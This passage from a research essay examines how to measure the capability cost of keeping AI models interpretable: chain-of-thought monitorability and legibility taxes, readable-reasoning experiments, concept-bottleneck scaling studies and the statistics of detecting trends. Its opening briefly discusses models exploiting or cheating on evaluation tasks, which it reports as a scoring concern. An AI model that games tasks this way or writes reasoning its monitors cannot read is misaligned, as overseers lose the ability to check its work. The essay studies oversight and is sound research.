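Counting exploits as failures is the best default because developers want models that do the intended work. This may understate ability, though, since a model could have solved some of those tasks properly if it had tried. Leaving exploits out is worse for a comparison because the two models are then scored on different sets of tasks. METR believes that prompts and instruction wording can affect how often a model cheats, so both models should get the same warnings about what the task disallows. Researchers should choose the scoring rule before testing and publish the number of exploits for each model.

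### The monitorability tax

Requiring a model to reason readably constrains it, but also affects elicitation, because writing out the steps gives the model time to think. Models that write more tend to answer better, and they also give people more to check. Changing the thinking budget therefore changes both the system's capability and its readability.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studied the two together. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint, from what the observer can see. OpenAI used 13 evaluations with 24 environments in total, and the observer was another language model that read the first model's reasoning.

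To compare models of different sizes, the researchers trained a family whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude. They gave every model reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, then ran each model at many levels of reasoning effort. They measured capability as the average pass rate on GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2025 (a mathematics contest) and Codeforces (competitive programming). They then compared the models' monitorability at equal capability, interpolating between the measured effort levels.

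A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model at low effort, and it was easier to monitor. One plausible reason is that a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of the work without writing it down. Using the smaller model requires extra inference compute, which OpenAI calls the monitorability tax.

OpenAI also uses the term for a different quantity, the loss of capability at equal inference compute. Suppose a large model scores 70 percent with 1 unit of inference compute and 74 percent with 4 units, while a small model needs 4 units to score 70 percent. The tax is then a factor of 4 in compute at equal capability, or 4 percentage points at equal compute. OpenAI describes the capability loss as small, but neither version has a single figure, because both depend on which models and effort levels a developer compares. The smaller model also takes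 less compute to train, a saving that neither version includes.

The experiment has several limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model was well off the trend in monitorability, perhaps by chance. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the tax may differ on unfamiliar work. The comparison also leaves out how long users wait for an answer. Finally, OpenAI imposed no constraint on these models, so the tax is what a developer gives up by choosing the more readable of two ordinary models. Requiring a given model to reason readably could mean giving up much more.

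### What training for readability costs

The capability lost by keeping reasoning readable may change between generations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that almost all the pressure in earlier training came from text that people had written or judged. Reinforcement learning on the correctness of final answers doesn't reward text that people can follow, so readability may decline as developers put more compute into it. If unreadable reasoning also works better, preventing it would sacrifice more capability. However, OpenAI found that monitorability improved early in two of its large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little, although much larger runs might behave differently.

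DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the best-known attempt to measure how much capability a model loses when its reasoning is made readable. Its R1-Zero model learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, Guo and colleagues first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. They then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. The table gives scores in percent at four points. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics contest and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

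| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| After the readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

On AIME, the model trained for readability scored 18.9 points below R1-Zero after the first stage, 3.9 below after the second, and 1.9 above when finished. On CNMO, the finished model was still 9.3 points below. These differences don't isolate the effect of requiring readable reasoning. Guo and colleagues attribute the first-stage drop to the small set of examples used, and the later stages included a great deal of training that R1-Zero never had. A proper baseline would have had all the same training without the readability requirements.

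Guo and colleagues came closer to this with a separate experiment on the language reward alone. They report a slight loss of performance in a 7-billion-parameter model, with mathematics scores about the same and coding scores a little lower. This is the cleanest published estimate, but it covers a weak requirement, because a chain of thought could consist entirely of English words and still make no sense.

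A language reward can also lower accuracy for reasons that have little to do with readability. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a small model trained to reason in the language of the question. Without the language reward, the model was more accurate but answered every question in English. For someone who reads English, this version was no harder to follow. The reward lowered accuracy mostly by making the model work in languages it knew less well.

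#### Removing the unreadable part

Another approach is to delete the unreadable part of a model's reasoning and measure how much worse its answers get. In a test, QwQ, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, gave 36 percent more wrong answers when its reasoning was cut off where it became hard to read and it had to answer immediately.

This probably overstates how much capability the model loses by reasoning readably, because the cut also removed thinking time and left the model in a situation its training had not prepared it for. Researchers could check how much this matters by cutting off readable reasoning at the same length. They could also train a copy of the model on readable reasoning and give it the full thinking budget. When QwQ attempted each question 100 times, readability and correctness were almost uncorrelated, so readable reasoning might well have been just as effective.

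The elicitation setup can itself cause unreadable text. DeepSeek-R1 often produced gibberish through one hosting company and almost none through another, where it also answered more questions correctly. Before estimating how much capability a readability constraint removes, researchers should check that the host runs the model properly.

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* provides similar evidence. Some of its training runs on mathematics produced highly accurate models whose reasoning contained nonsensical tokens, but the reasoning usually also included a small readable part that solved the problem. If the nonsensical tokens didn't help solve the problem, training a model to leave them out should reduce its accuracy very little.

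#### The legibility tax

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correctness, accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer and eventually became unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution made more mistakes than they did with the original model's solutions.

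The researchers then rewarded solutions that were correct and also convinced a much smaller model, the verifier. In each round they trained a new verifier to tell correct solutions from convincing wrong ones. By the end, people could check the solutions as easily as those from the original model. Accuracy was substantially higher than at the start, but lower than that of the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this shortfall the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report a tax of 20 points, from accuracies of 60 and 80 percent.

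The tax depends partly on the size of the verifier. A verifier with about a thousandth of the main model's compute worked well. One as large as the main model produced solutions that were accurate but hard to read, and one with a ten-thousandth of its compute produced solutions that were neither accurate nor readable. Kirchner and colleagues caution that badly chosen training settings might explain the results at both extremes. Still, a developer who used a larger verifier in each generation could make the tax appear to fall while the solutions became harder for people to check.

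Kim and Lee trained a similar system on a smaller model, Llama 2 7B. It got 22.3 percent of the test problems right, while a model trained only for correct answers got 57.0. The legibility tax rises from 20 points in the 2024 paper to about 35 in the 2026 paper, but the later experiment used a weaker model. Kim and Lee also suggest elicitation as a cause, because their readable model had to write its proof without reasoning first.

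To reduce the tax, they split the work between two models. The solver, trained only for correctness, answers the problem, and the translator turns its solution into one that a verifier can check. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, and the combined system got 56.9 percent right, so the tax almost disappeared.

That result is encouraging for anyone who wants checkable answers, but part of the improvement comes from loosening the constraint. Only the translation has to be readable, so the solver can reason in any way that works. The system also writes two solutions of up to 2,048 tokens each, so it uses more inference compute than the solver alone. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

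### A protocol for equal elicitation

#### Equal search budgets

Researchers should give both models the same budget for finding good prompts, tools and settings, measured in trials, compute and working hours. They should choose the settings on one set of questions and report the score on another.

This separation matters because the top score among many prompts is partly luck. Suppose every prompt has a true score of 65 percent and researchers test each one on 200 questions. Each measured score then has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of 50 prompts will score about 7.6 points too high on average, and the best of 5 about 3.9 points too high. Trying 50 prompts on the baseline and 5 on the constrained model would therefore create a gap of nearly 4 points between two equally good models, unless researchers score the chosen prompts again on fresh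 questions.

Even with an equal budget, the baseline benefits from years of public experience with ordinary models. Researchers can check for this advantage by plotting each model's best score against the amount of searching. If the baseline has levelled off but the constrained model is still improving when the budget runs out, the measured capability cost is probably too high.

#### Full curves of score against inference compute

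A single thinking budget gives a single point on a curve, and the gap may be quite different elsewhere. In this invented example, each row allows four times as much inference compute as the row before:

| Inference compute | Baseline | Constrained model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| 4 | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| 16 | 68% | 62% | 6 points |
| 64 | 72% | 71% | 1 point |

If one generation's developers report the first row and the next generation's report the last, the capability gap seems to shrink by nine tenths. Researchers can also measure, as with training compute, how much more inference compute the constrained model needs to reach the same score. Interpolating on a log scale gives a factor of 3.2 at a score of 50 percent, 3.0 at 60 percent and 2.5 at 68 percent. The constrained model therefore needs about three times as much compute per answer over most of the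 range, and the gap in the last row is small mostly because the baseline has nearly stopped improving.

The horizontal axis should be compute or money spent, because a higher effort setting doesn't always mean more spending. With the Standard harness, Astra's run at max effort cost $26,098, while its run at medium effort cost $48,090. Token counts are also unreliable if the two models use different amounts of compute per token.

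#### Old models with new tools

When better tools appear, researchers should run the earlier generation again with them. The table extends the example from the start of this section to a second generation, which only ever used the new tools:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 60% and 55%, gap 5 | 70% and 57%, gap 13 |
| Second generation | – | 80% and 70%, gap 10 |

Without the rerun, the gap seems to double from 5 points to 10. With the same tools for both generations, it falls from 13 points to 10, and in logits it barely changes, from 0.57 to 0.54. Reruns require access to the old models, so researchers should keep copies where they can. If a company offers a model only through its own service, researchers should save the model's full outputs before the company withdraws it, so they can at least apply new scoring rules later.

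OpenAI has done something like this for monitorability. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company added results from its full set of evaluations to the published documentation for four earlier models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 thinking.

They also found that a scoring flaw had created a false trend. Some of the evaluations compare 30 answers to a question with a hint to 30 without it, and test whether a monitor can detect the hint's influence in the reasoning. The original method kept every question where the hint seemed to have any effect, including those where the apparent effect was chance and there was no influence to detect. Late in one training run, the hint in one test had almost stopped affecting the answers, so most of the apparent effects were chance and monitorability appeared to drop.

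The corrected method uses 18 of every 30 answers to choose the questions and the other 12 to measure monitorability. In the later part of that run, it left too few valid questions to report a score. Requiring the model to return to its earlier monitorability score would have made it less capable because of a problem in the metric.

#### A fixed judge of readability

Readability depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* defines it by whether weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that larger monitors generally extract more information from the same reasoning. If researchers use the latest model as the judge in each generation, reasoning could seem to become more readable, and making it readable could seem to sacrifice less capability, only because the judges have improved.

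The judge should therefore be an open model whose parameters researchers can store, with a fixed prompt and thinking budget. With each new generation of models, it should rescore a stored sample of old reasoning. If those scores change, something in the set-up has changed. Developers shouldn't use the same judge in training, since a model could learn to score well without its reasoning becoming easier for people to follow.

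In every generation, a panel of people with the same background and time limit should check the judge. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions that were easier for a small verifier to check were also easier for people, but only for school mathematics. Guan and colleagues distinguish reasoning that leaves out relevant information from reasoning that includes it in a form the monitor can't understand. The panel should report these two problems separately because they have different remedies. A step such as 2 × 2 = 4 can be left out without harm if the reader already knows it.

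With the judge fixed, researchers can report how much capability the constraint removes at a set level of readability, such as reasoning that 80 percent of the panel can check correctly within 45 seconds. Both models get the same questions and the same range of inference compute, but only the constrained model must meet that level. If a later generation can meet it only by writing much longer explanations, the extra compute will appear on its curve, and people may need more than 45 seconds to read them.

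## What would show that the cost is growing

To test for a trend, researchers can fit a straight line to the logarithm of the cost multiplier across several generations:

ln m = a + b·x + error

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the constrained model's training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies m by e^b, where b is the slope. With a slope of 0.1, the multiplier m rises by about 10.5 percent for each tenfold increase. Using the logarithm of m makes a rise from 1.2 to 1.5 count the same as a rise from 4 to 5, since both are increases of a quarter.

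### What the regression has to hold fixed

The slope describes the effect of human concepts only if the constraint, the vocabulary policy, the rule for choosing the baseline and the elicitation stay the same for every point. Researchers should fit a separate line for each vocabulary policy they want to compare.

The stage of training and the split of compute between model size and data also belong on this list. Madsen and colleagues measured how much the information in Steerling-8B's labelled and unlabelled concepts overlaps, and their measure rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when they tuned the model to follow instructions. Guide Labs reports that larger networks detect concepts better and keep the two kinds more separate, while more training text brings each concept closer to the meaning of its name. Two models with equal compute can therefore have constraints of different quality if they split that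 compute differently.

Researchers can also use ability instead of compute as x. Using compute shows what happens when a developer scales up one recipe, but ability fits the AlphaZero argument better because that argument concerns how good models are, however they got there. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark scores, a tenfold increase in compute with the same method raises ability by about 0.39 units.

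Using ability instead of compute as the predictor, x, creates two problems. First, measurements of ability contain random error, which usually pulls the slope towards zero and makes a changing cost look fixed. Second, if a constrained run goes badly by chance, its multiplier, m, rises and its measured ability falls, which creates a spurious negative slope. Researchers should therefore estimate ability from runs they didn't use to calculate m.

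### The pattern each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Slope with only human concepts allowed | What else should appear |
|---|---|---|
| The cost is growing | Positive, with a 95% interval that excludes zero | A bottleneck with freely learned concepts shows a smaller slope or none |
| The cost is shrinking | Negative, with a 95% interval that excludes zero | A bottleneck with random concepts doesn't improve as fast |
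| The cost is fixed | An interval that lies wholly inside a narrow band around zero, chosen in advance | The slope stays in the band when researchers leave out any one generation |
| The cost only appears to move | Positive or negative | The slope disappears when researchers rerun the old models with the new settings, or a placebo pair shows the same slope |

A placebo pair is two unconstrained models that differ only in their random starting point. Researchers treat one as if it were constrained, giving it the same tuning budget, prompts and tools as the real constrained model. The pair's true multiplier is 1 in every generation, so any slope beyond noise comes from the measurement.

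An interval that includes zero isn't enough to satisfy the third row. Very noisy data also produce such an interval, so it doesn't show that the cost is fixed.

A straight line may also be the wrong shape. If the constrained model has a higher loss floor, which the baseline can reach with some finite compute C₀, the multiplier approaches C/C₀, and its slope steepens until it rises nearly tenfold for every tenfold increase in compute. In the earlier invented example where the gap stayed at 0.05 nats, the multiplier grows by a factor of about 1.20 per decade of compute over the first thousandfold increase and 1.57 per decade over the next. A steepening slope is a worse sign than a steady one with the same average.

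### How small a trend four generations can reveal

Suppose researchers have four generations, each one decade of compute apart, and the standard error of each ln m is 0.2. That is an uncertainty of roughly 20 percent in each multiplier. The standard error of the slope is

SE(b) = s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

where s is the error of each point and x̄ is the average of the x values. The four generations lie at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 decades from the average. The squares add up to 5, so the standard error is 0.2/√5, or 0.089 per decade.

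If researchers know the error of 0.2 from repeated runs, the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the slope. If they estimate the error from the scatter of the four points around the line, only two degrees of freedom remain, and the factor rises to 4.30. The table gives the smallest measured growth whose interval excludes zero. The second column assumes that the error estimated from the scatter equals the true value of 0.2.

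| | Error known | Error estimated from the four points |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per decade | 0.175 | 0.385 |
| Growth of m per decade | 1.19 times | 1.47 times |
| Growth of m over all three decades | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |

A multiplier that started at 1.5 would have to reach about 2.5 in the first case and 4.8 in the second. Even with a known error, the test would miss a true growth rate of 1.19 about half the time. The true rate has to be about 1.28 for an 80 percent chance of detection.

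In research on training methods, Gundlach and colleagues found a gap between LSTMs and transformers that grows by a factor of 1.9 per decade. A study of four generations would very probably detect a trend that steep. Their exponents for transformers with and without later improvements imply growth by a factor of about 1.10 per decade, which a study of four generations usually couldn't distinguish from no growth.

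The spacing of the generations matters more than their number. Two generations three decades apart would give a standard error of 0.094, nearly as low as with all four. The middle two would still help show whether the line is straight and provide some check on the error. If the four generations were spaced only half a decade apart, the standard error would double.

Repeating the runs helps if their errors are independent. With three such constrained runs in each generation, the smallest detectable growth falls to a factor of about 1.12 per decade, even when researchers estimate the error from the data. But if researchers compare all three runs with the same badly tuned baseline, the comparisons share its error, and averaging does not remove it.

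Later generations also need more precise loss measurements. On the invented scaling curve used earlier, an error of 0.2 in ln m corresponds to a loss error of about 0.03 nats in the first generation and 0.012 nats after a thousandfold increase in compute. If the measurements don't improve, the newest points are the least reliable, and the regression should give them less weight.

Showing that the cost is fixed requires even more precision. Suppose researchers decide in advance to count a change of up to 10 percent per decade as fixed. Even if the measured slope is exactly zero, the interval fits inside that band only if the error of each ln m is below about 0.11.

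### Guide Labs' paired scaling experiment

The scaling study by Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs is the largest published test of a trend under human-concept constraints. They trained four model families: next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. The two families in each pair share the same transformer design, data, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, so comparing them is much better than comparing Steerling-8B with other companies' models.

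The researchers used fixed-compute sweeps. At each of four compute levels, they trained networks of four to six sizes and adjusted the number of training tokens so that every run landed within 15 percent of the target compute. Loss plotted against size forms a U, because a network that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large sees too little text. They fitted a parabola to each U and took its lowest point as the best loss for that compute level. A straight line fitted to the four best losses on logarithmic axes gives the loss exponent, and a separate fit to all the runs gives the loss floor. They calculated the 90 percent intervals in the table by refitting the curves 10,000 times on resampled errors.

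| Family | Compute levels (10¹⁹ FLOPs) | Loss exponent | Fitted floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.6, 1, 3, 10 | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.857 (1.522 to 1.928) |
| Next-token with concepts | 1, 3, 11, 30.9 | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.193 (0.490 to 1.587) |
| Diffusion | 0.6, 1, 3, 10 | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.658 (1.950 to 2.839) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 1, 3, 11, 30.9 | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.942 (0.137 to 2.471) |

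#### What the exponents imply

The change in exponents, which the paper calls a small, fixed offset, makes the cost multiplier m change steadily with compute C. If there is no loss floor, m is proportional to C^(1 − α′/α), where α and α′ are the sizes of the baseline's and the constrained model's exponents. For next-token models, the exponent on C is 1 − 0.070/0.060, or −0.167, so m falls by a factor of 1.5 with each tenfold increase in compute. For diffusion models, it is 1 − 0.072/0.053, or −0.358, so m falls by a factor of 2.3. Between the least and most favourable ends of the published intervals, the factor ranges from 1.2 to 1.7 for next-token models and from 1.6 to 3.4 for diffusion models.

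Taken at face value, these numbers are more favorable than the paper's own claim. They also differ from the company's December 2025 result, in which Ismail and colleagues trained three sizes of each family and found the lines for models with and without concepts "essentially parallel", which would mean a constant multiplier. But the earlier design passed only the sum of the concepts to the output layer, whereas the later one adds back a residual. The two publications also calculate compute differently. The change from a fixed cost to a falling one may therefore reflect a change in the constraint or in how compute was calculated.

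#### Why the fall can't be taken at face value

The multiplier can't keep falling for long. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs, nearly three orders of magnitude more than the largest unconstrained runs. If the multiplier shrank by a factor of 2.3 for each tenfold increase in compute, it would shrink by a factor of about 11 over that range. Unless it started at 11 or higher, it would drop below 1, which the nesting check rules out for a well-trained baseline.

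The fitted floors have the same problem. In both pairs, the floor is about 0.7 nats lower with the concept module than without it. Madsen and colleagues used the small diffusion runs with concepts to predict a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B. The fitted floor for diffusion models without concepts is 2.658 nats, so the two fits together imply that Steerling-8B should have a lower loss than any diffusion model without concepts, however large. Loss floors are unreliable in general, and the intervals for these are wide enough to allow other values, but the central estimates can't both be right if the baselines are well trained.

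Steerling-8B's actual loss was 2.72 nats. The fit with a floor predicted a loss 0.11 nats too low, while a straight line with the steep exponent predicted about 2.25, which was 0.47 too low. The steep improvement in the small constrained models evidently didn't last. Steerling-8B's different data and masking schedule could explain part of the error.

Madsen and colleagues attribute the steep slopes to their fixed concept library, which burdens the smallest models most. They say the constrained families' exponents are therefore probably steeper than the long-run rate. If they're right, the experiment hasn't measured the underlying trend.

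A rough calculation suggests that the module's own computation could explain part of the fall in m. For next-token models, the exponents imply that m falls by a factor of 1.77 over the constrained runs' full range of compute. If the best network grows from about 200 million to 1.5 billion parameters over that range, which is close to the growth rate the paper fitted, then by the paper's compute formula the module adds 31 percent to the compute per token at the low end of the range and 10 percent at the high end. That would explain nearly a third of the fall. If the best networks were smaller, growing from 85 million to 800 million parameters, it would explain about half. The rest could come from concept objectives that small networks struggle to meet, from using one learning rate for everything, or from a real decline in the cost of the concepts.

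#### How much the runs overlap

The constrained and unconstrained runs overlap over only about one decade of compute, from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. Three constrained levels fall in or very near that range. If each ln m had an error of 0.2, a slope fitted to those three points would have an error of 0.27 per decade. The smallest detectable change in m would then be a factor of 1.7 per decade if the error were known. If researchers had to estimate the error from the three points, which leave one degree of freedom, the smallest detectable change would be a factor of about 31 per decade.

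The published intervals imply errors much smaller than 0.2, but they are probably too narrow. They reflect how far the networks lie from each fitted parabola. A parabola has three parameters, so with only four to six sizes it will pass close to most of the points whether or not the losses are accurate. Resampling also can't detect an error that affects a whole family, such as a learning rate that suits one design better than the other. However, one check supports the exponent for diffusion models with concepts, which was −0.073 before the final phase of training and −0.072 after it.

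Extra baselines would help more than extra analysis. An unconstrained sweep at 30.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs would extend the comparison to about one and a half decades of compute. If the error is known, this would reduce the smallest detectable change from a factor of 1.7 per decade to 1.4. Adding an unconstrained twin of Steerling-8B would lower it to about 1.14, but the result would then depend heavily on that one pair.

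The twin also matters because small runs can miss problems that appear later. Guide Labs chose the masking schedule for Steerling-8B after it showed a very slight advantage in validation loss in a trial at about 1 billion parameters, but the schedule later hurt the model's test scores. Labelled and unlabelled concepts also became entangled late in the full run, which the researchers hadn't seen in the trials. The scaling sweeps would also miss a capability cost that appears only in long training runs.

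The experiment provides evidence that the concept module, with its residual open, did not cause a penalty that grew quickly between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Such a penalty should have made the constrained exponents shallower than the baselines', but they were steeper in both pairs. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a strict constraint, since removing the residual from a model of about 1 billion parameters noticeably reduced its performance. The results are also a company's report on its own product, and no outside group appears to have repeated the experiment.

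### How the choice of window sets the sign

A short series can rise or fall depending on which part of it researchers use. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) provides an example from AI services. It tests whether the price of a completed task has fallen once model quality is held constant, by regressing log price on the model's estimated ability and the month. To let the value of ability change over time, it fits the regression to successive windows of months and chains together the last monthly change from each window.

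With a 7-month window, the logarithm of the price per task rises by 0.79 a year, so the price more than doubles. With a 13-month window, the logarithm falls by 0.48 a year, a price drop of about 38 percent. Both series end in July 2026, but the first starts in September 2025 and the second in March 2026, because a longer window needs more months of data to produce its first change. The 95 percent intervals are −0.16 to +1.75 and −1.45 to +0.62, so both are compatible with a rise or a fall. Zhu concludes that the data don't establish a decline, and withdrew the per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper.

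One problem is that the study took the number of tokens each model uses per task from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and applied it to earlier months. Research on concept constraints would have the same weakness if researchers measured the number of active concepts in the newest model and assumed it was the same in older ones.

The fall in the price per token is a firmer result, but its size also depends on the dates. The price falls by 0.51 a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and by 0.43 if the series starts one month later. Adding August 2026 raises the rate to 0.73, largely because the prices for that month came from a different source. Two of the eighteen monthly changes account for half of the total fall, and the index doesn't fall over the last seven months. The capability lost to human-concept constraints could follow a similar pattern if one new architecture reduces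 it sharply and nothing changes for several generations afterwards.

With only four generations, researchers should choose the first and last ones before measuring anything, and also publish the slope with each generation left out in turn. Leaving out the first or last raises the slope's standard error from 0.089 to 0.141, so these estimates will vary. If leaving out a single generation changes the slope's sign, the series is too short to support a trend.

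Zhu also found that six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models behaved differently for models from different years, possibly because newer models had seen the questions in training. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of the models (the two orders had a correlation of 0.998), but in the simplest version of the analysis it slowed the estimated fall in price per token from 0.89 to 0.38 a year. This problem affects any regression on ability, because a slope depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Agreement on the ranking therefore doesn't validate a trend against ability.

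### When model size creates the trend

Another kind of false trend has appeared in research on whether neural networks are coming to represent the world in the same way. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks' internal states become more alike as the networks grow, even when one network works with images and another with text. To test this, researchers give two networks matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions, and calculate how similar the resulting states are.

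*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when their states are unrelated. For one family of scores, the value expected by chance is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of values in each state and n is the number of inputs. Doubling the width while testing on the same inputs therefore roughly doubles the chance score. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which raises the chance score for deeper networks because they have more pairs of layers to compare.

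To correct the scores, the researchers shuffled the inputs so that pictures no longer matched their captions, recalculated the score many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. When the original result was the best match among many layers, they repeated the whole search on each shuffle. After this correction, the upward trend largely disappeared in scores that compare the overall arrangement of the states. The same inputs were still close neighbours across networks. The chance level for that measure depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, so wider networks don't automatically score higher.

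In reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this interpretation. It argues that the comparison conflated the difference between local and global structure with the difference between relations and exact distances. In its corrected results, networks increasingly agree on which inputs are related, both locally and across the whole set. The agreement was weaker and its trend flatter when the measure required distances to match more strictly. Correcting for size was therefore necessary, but the answer still depended on how the researchers defined "similar".

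For human-concept constraints, the random-concept control serves a similar purpose to the shuffled inputs, and the chance level it measures also changes with the network's width.

Choosing the best of several designs can also create a false trend. Suppose researchers try 5 constrained designs in the first generation and 20 in the second, all with the same true multiplier, and report the lowest result each time. If each ln m has an independent error of 0.2, the reported multiplier will fall by about 13 percent on average from the first generation to the second. A fresh measurement of the chosen design removes this bias, as it does for the choice of prompts.

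### Strong evidence of growth

A rising multiplier has several possible explanations, so a convincing case for growth needs results that rule out the others:

- **A positive slope for a strict constraint under two vocabulary policies.** The strict version closes the residual and removes the unlabelled concepts. A positive slope with both a fixed and a rule-grown vocabulary means that learning new concepts at the permitted rate isn't enough to keep up with the models.
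- **A flat slope for the learned-concept control.** If the control rises just as fast, the human concepts aren't the reason. With independent errors of 0.2, four generations can detect growth of about 1.28 times per decade in the ratio of the two multipliers. Comparing both models with the same baseline curve should improve on this, because most of the baseline's error then cancels.
- **A larger effect on tasks where models surpass people.** Before testing, researchers should divide the tasks into those where the baselines beat the best human experts and those where they don't, then track the gap in logits for each group. The AlphaZero argument predicts that the gap will widen mainly in the first group. Chess would be a good place to start. Researchers could restrict successively stronger programs to human chess concepts and record how many rating points each one loses.
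- **The same direction with a second kind of constraint.** Readable reasoning is the obvious candidate, with the cost measured as extra inference compute at equal scores and a fixed judge of readability. The two slopes needn't have the same size, since the constraints work differently. But a rise in both would be hard to blame on the engineering of concept layers. Ideally a different group would run this test.

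The first two results together would already be a serious warning, because they would show that the human vocabulary itself was becoming more restrictive. But without the third, we would not know whether stronger models were using ideas that people lack or had just become better at exploiting fine distinctions that the list leaves out.

### Strong evidence of shrinkage

The case for a shrinking cost needs a matching set of results, with extra protection against overhead and bypasses:

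- **A negative slope for the strict constraint with a fixed vocabulary.** The slope should stay negative when researchers leave out the concept module's own compute and when they give smaller networks proportionally shorter lists.
- **A slower fall in both controls.** If random concepts improve as quickly as human ones, the list has probably become long enough to carry almost any information. If freely learned concepts improve as quickly, better engineering explains the fall. That would still be good news for developers, but it wouldn't show that human concepts suit stronger models better.
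- **A fall on tasks where models surpass people.** A decline limited to ordinary web text would leave the AlphaZero argument untouched.
- **The same direction with readable reasoning or another constraint**, preferably from researchers who have no product that depends on the answer.

Shrinkage is also harder to detect than growth when the cost is already small. The multiplier can rise without limit, but it shouldn't fall below 1 if the baseline is well trained. If a constraint's multiplier is 1.1, ln m can fall by at most 0.095, which is less than half the assumed error of a single measurement. In the four-generation design, even if the error is known, a steady decline has to reduce the multiplier by a factor of about 1.7 in total before the interval excludes zero. If the first generation's multiplier is below 1.7, that design has little chance of confirming a decline, even if the cost disappears.
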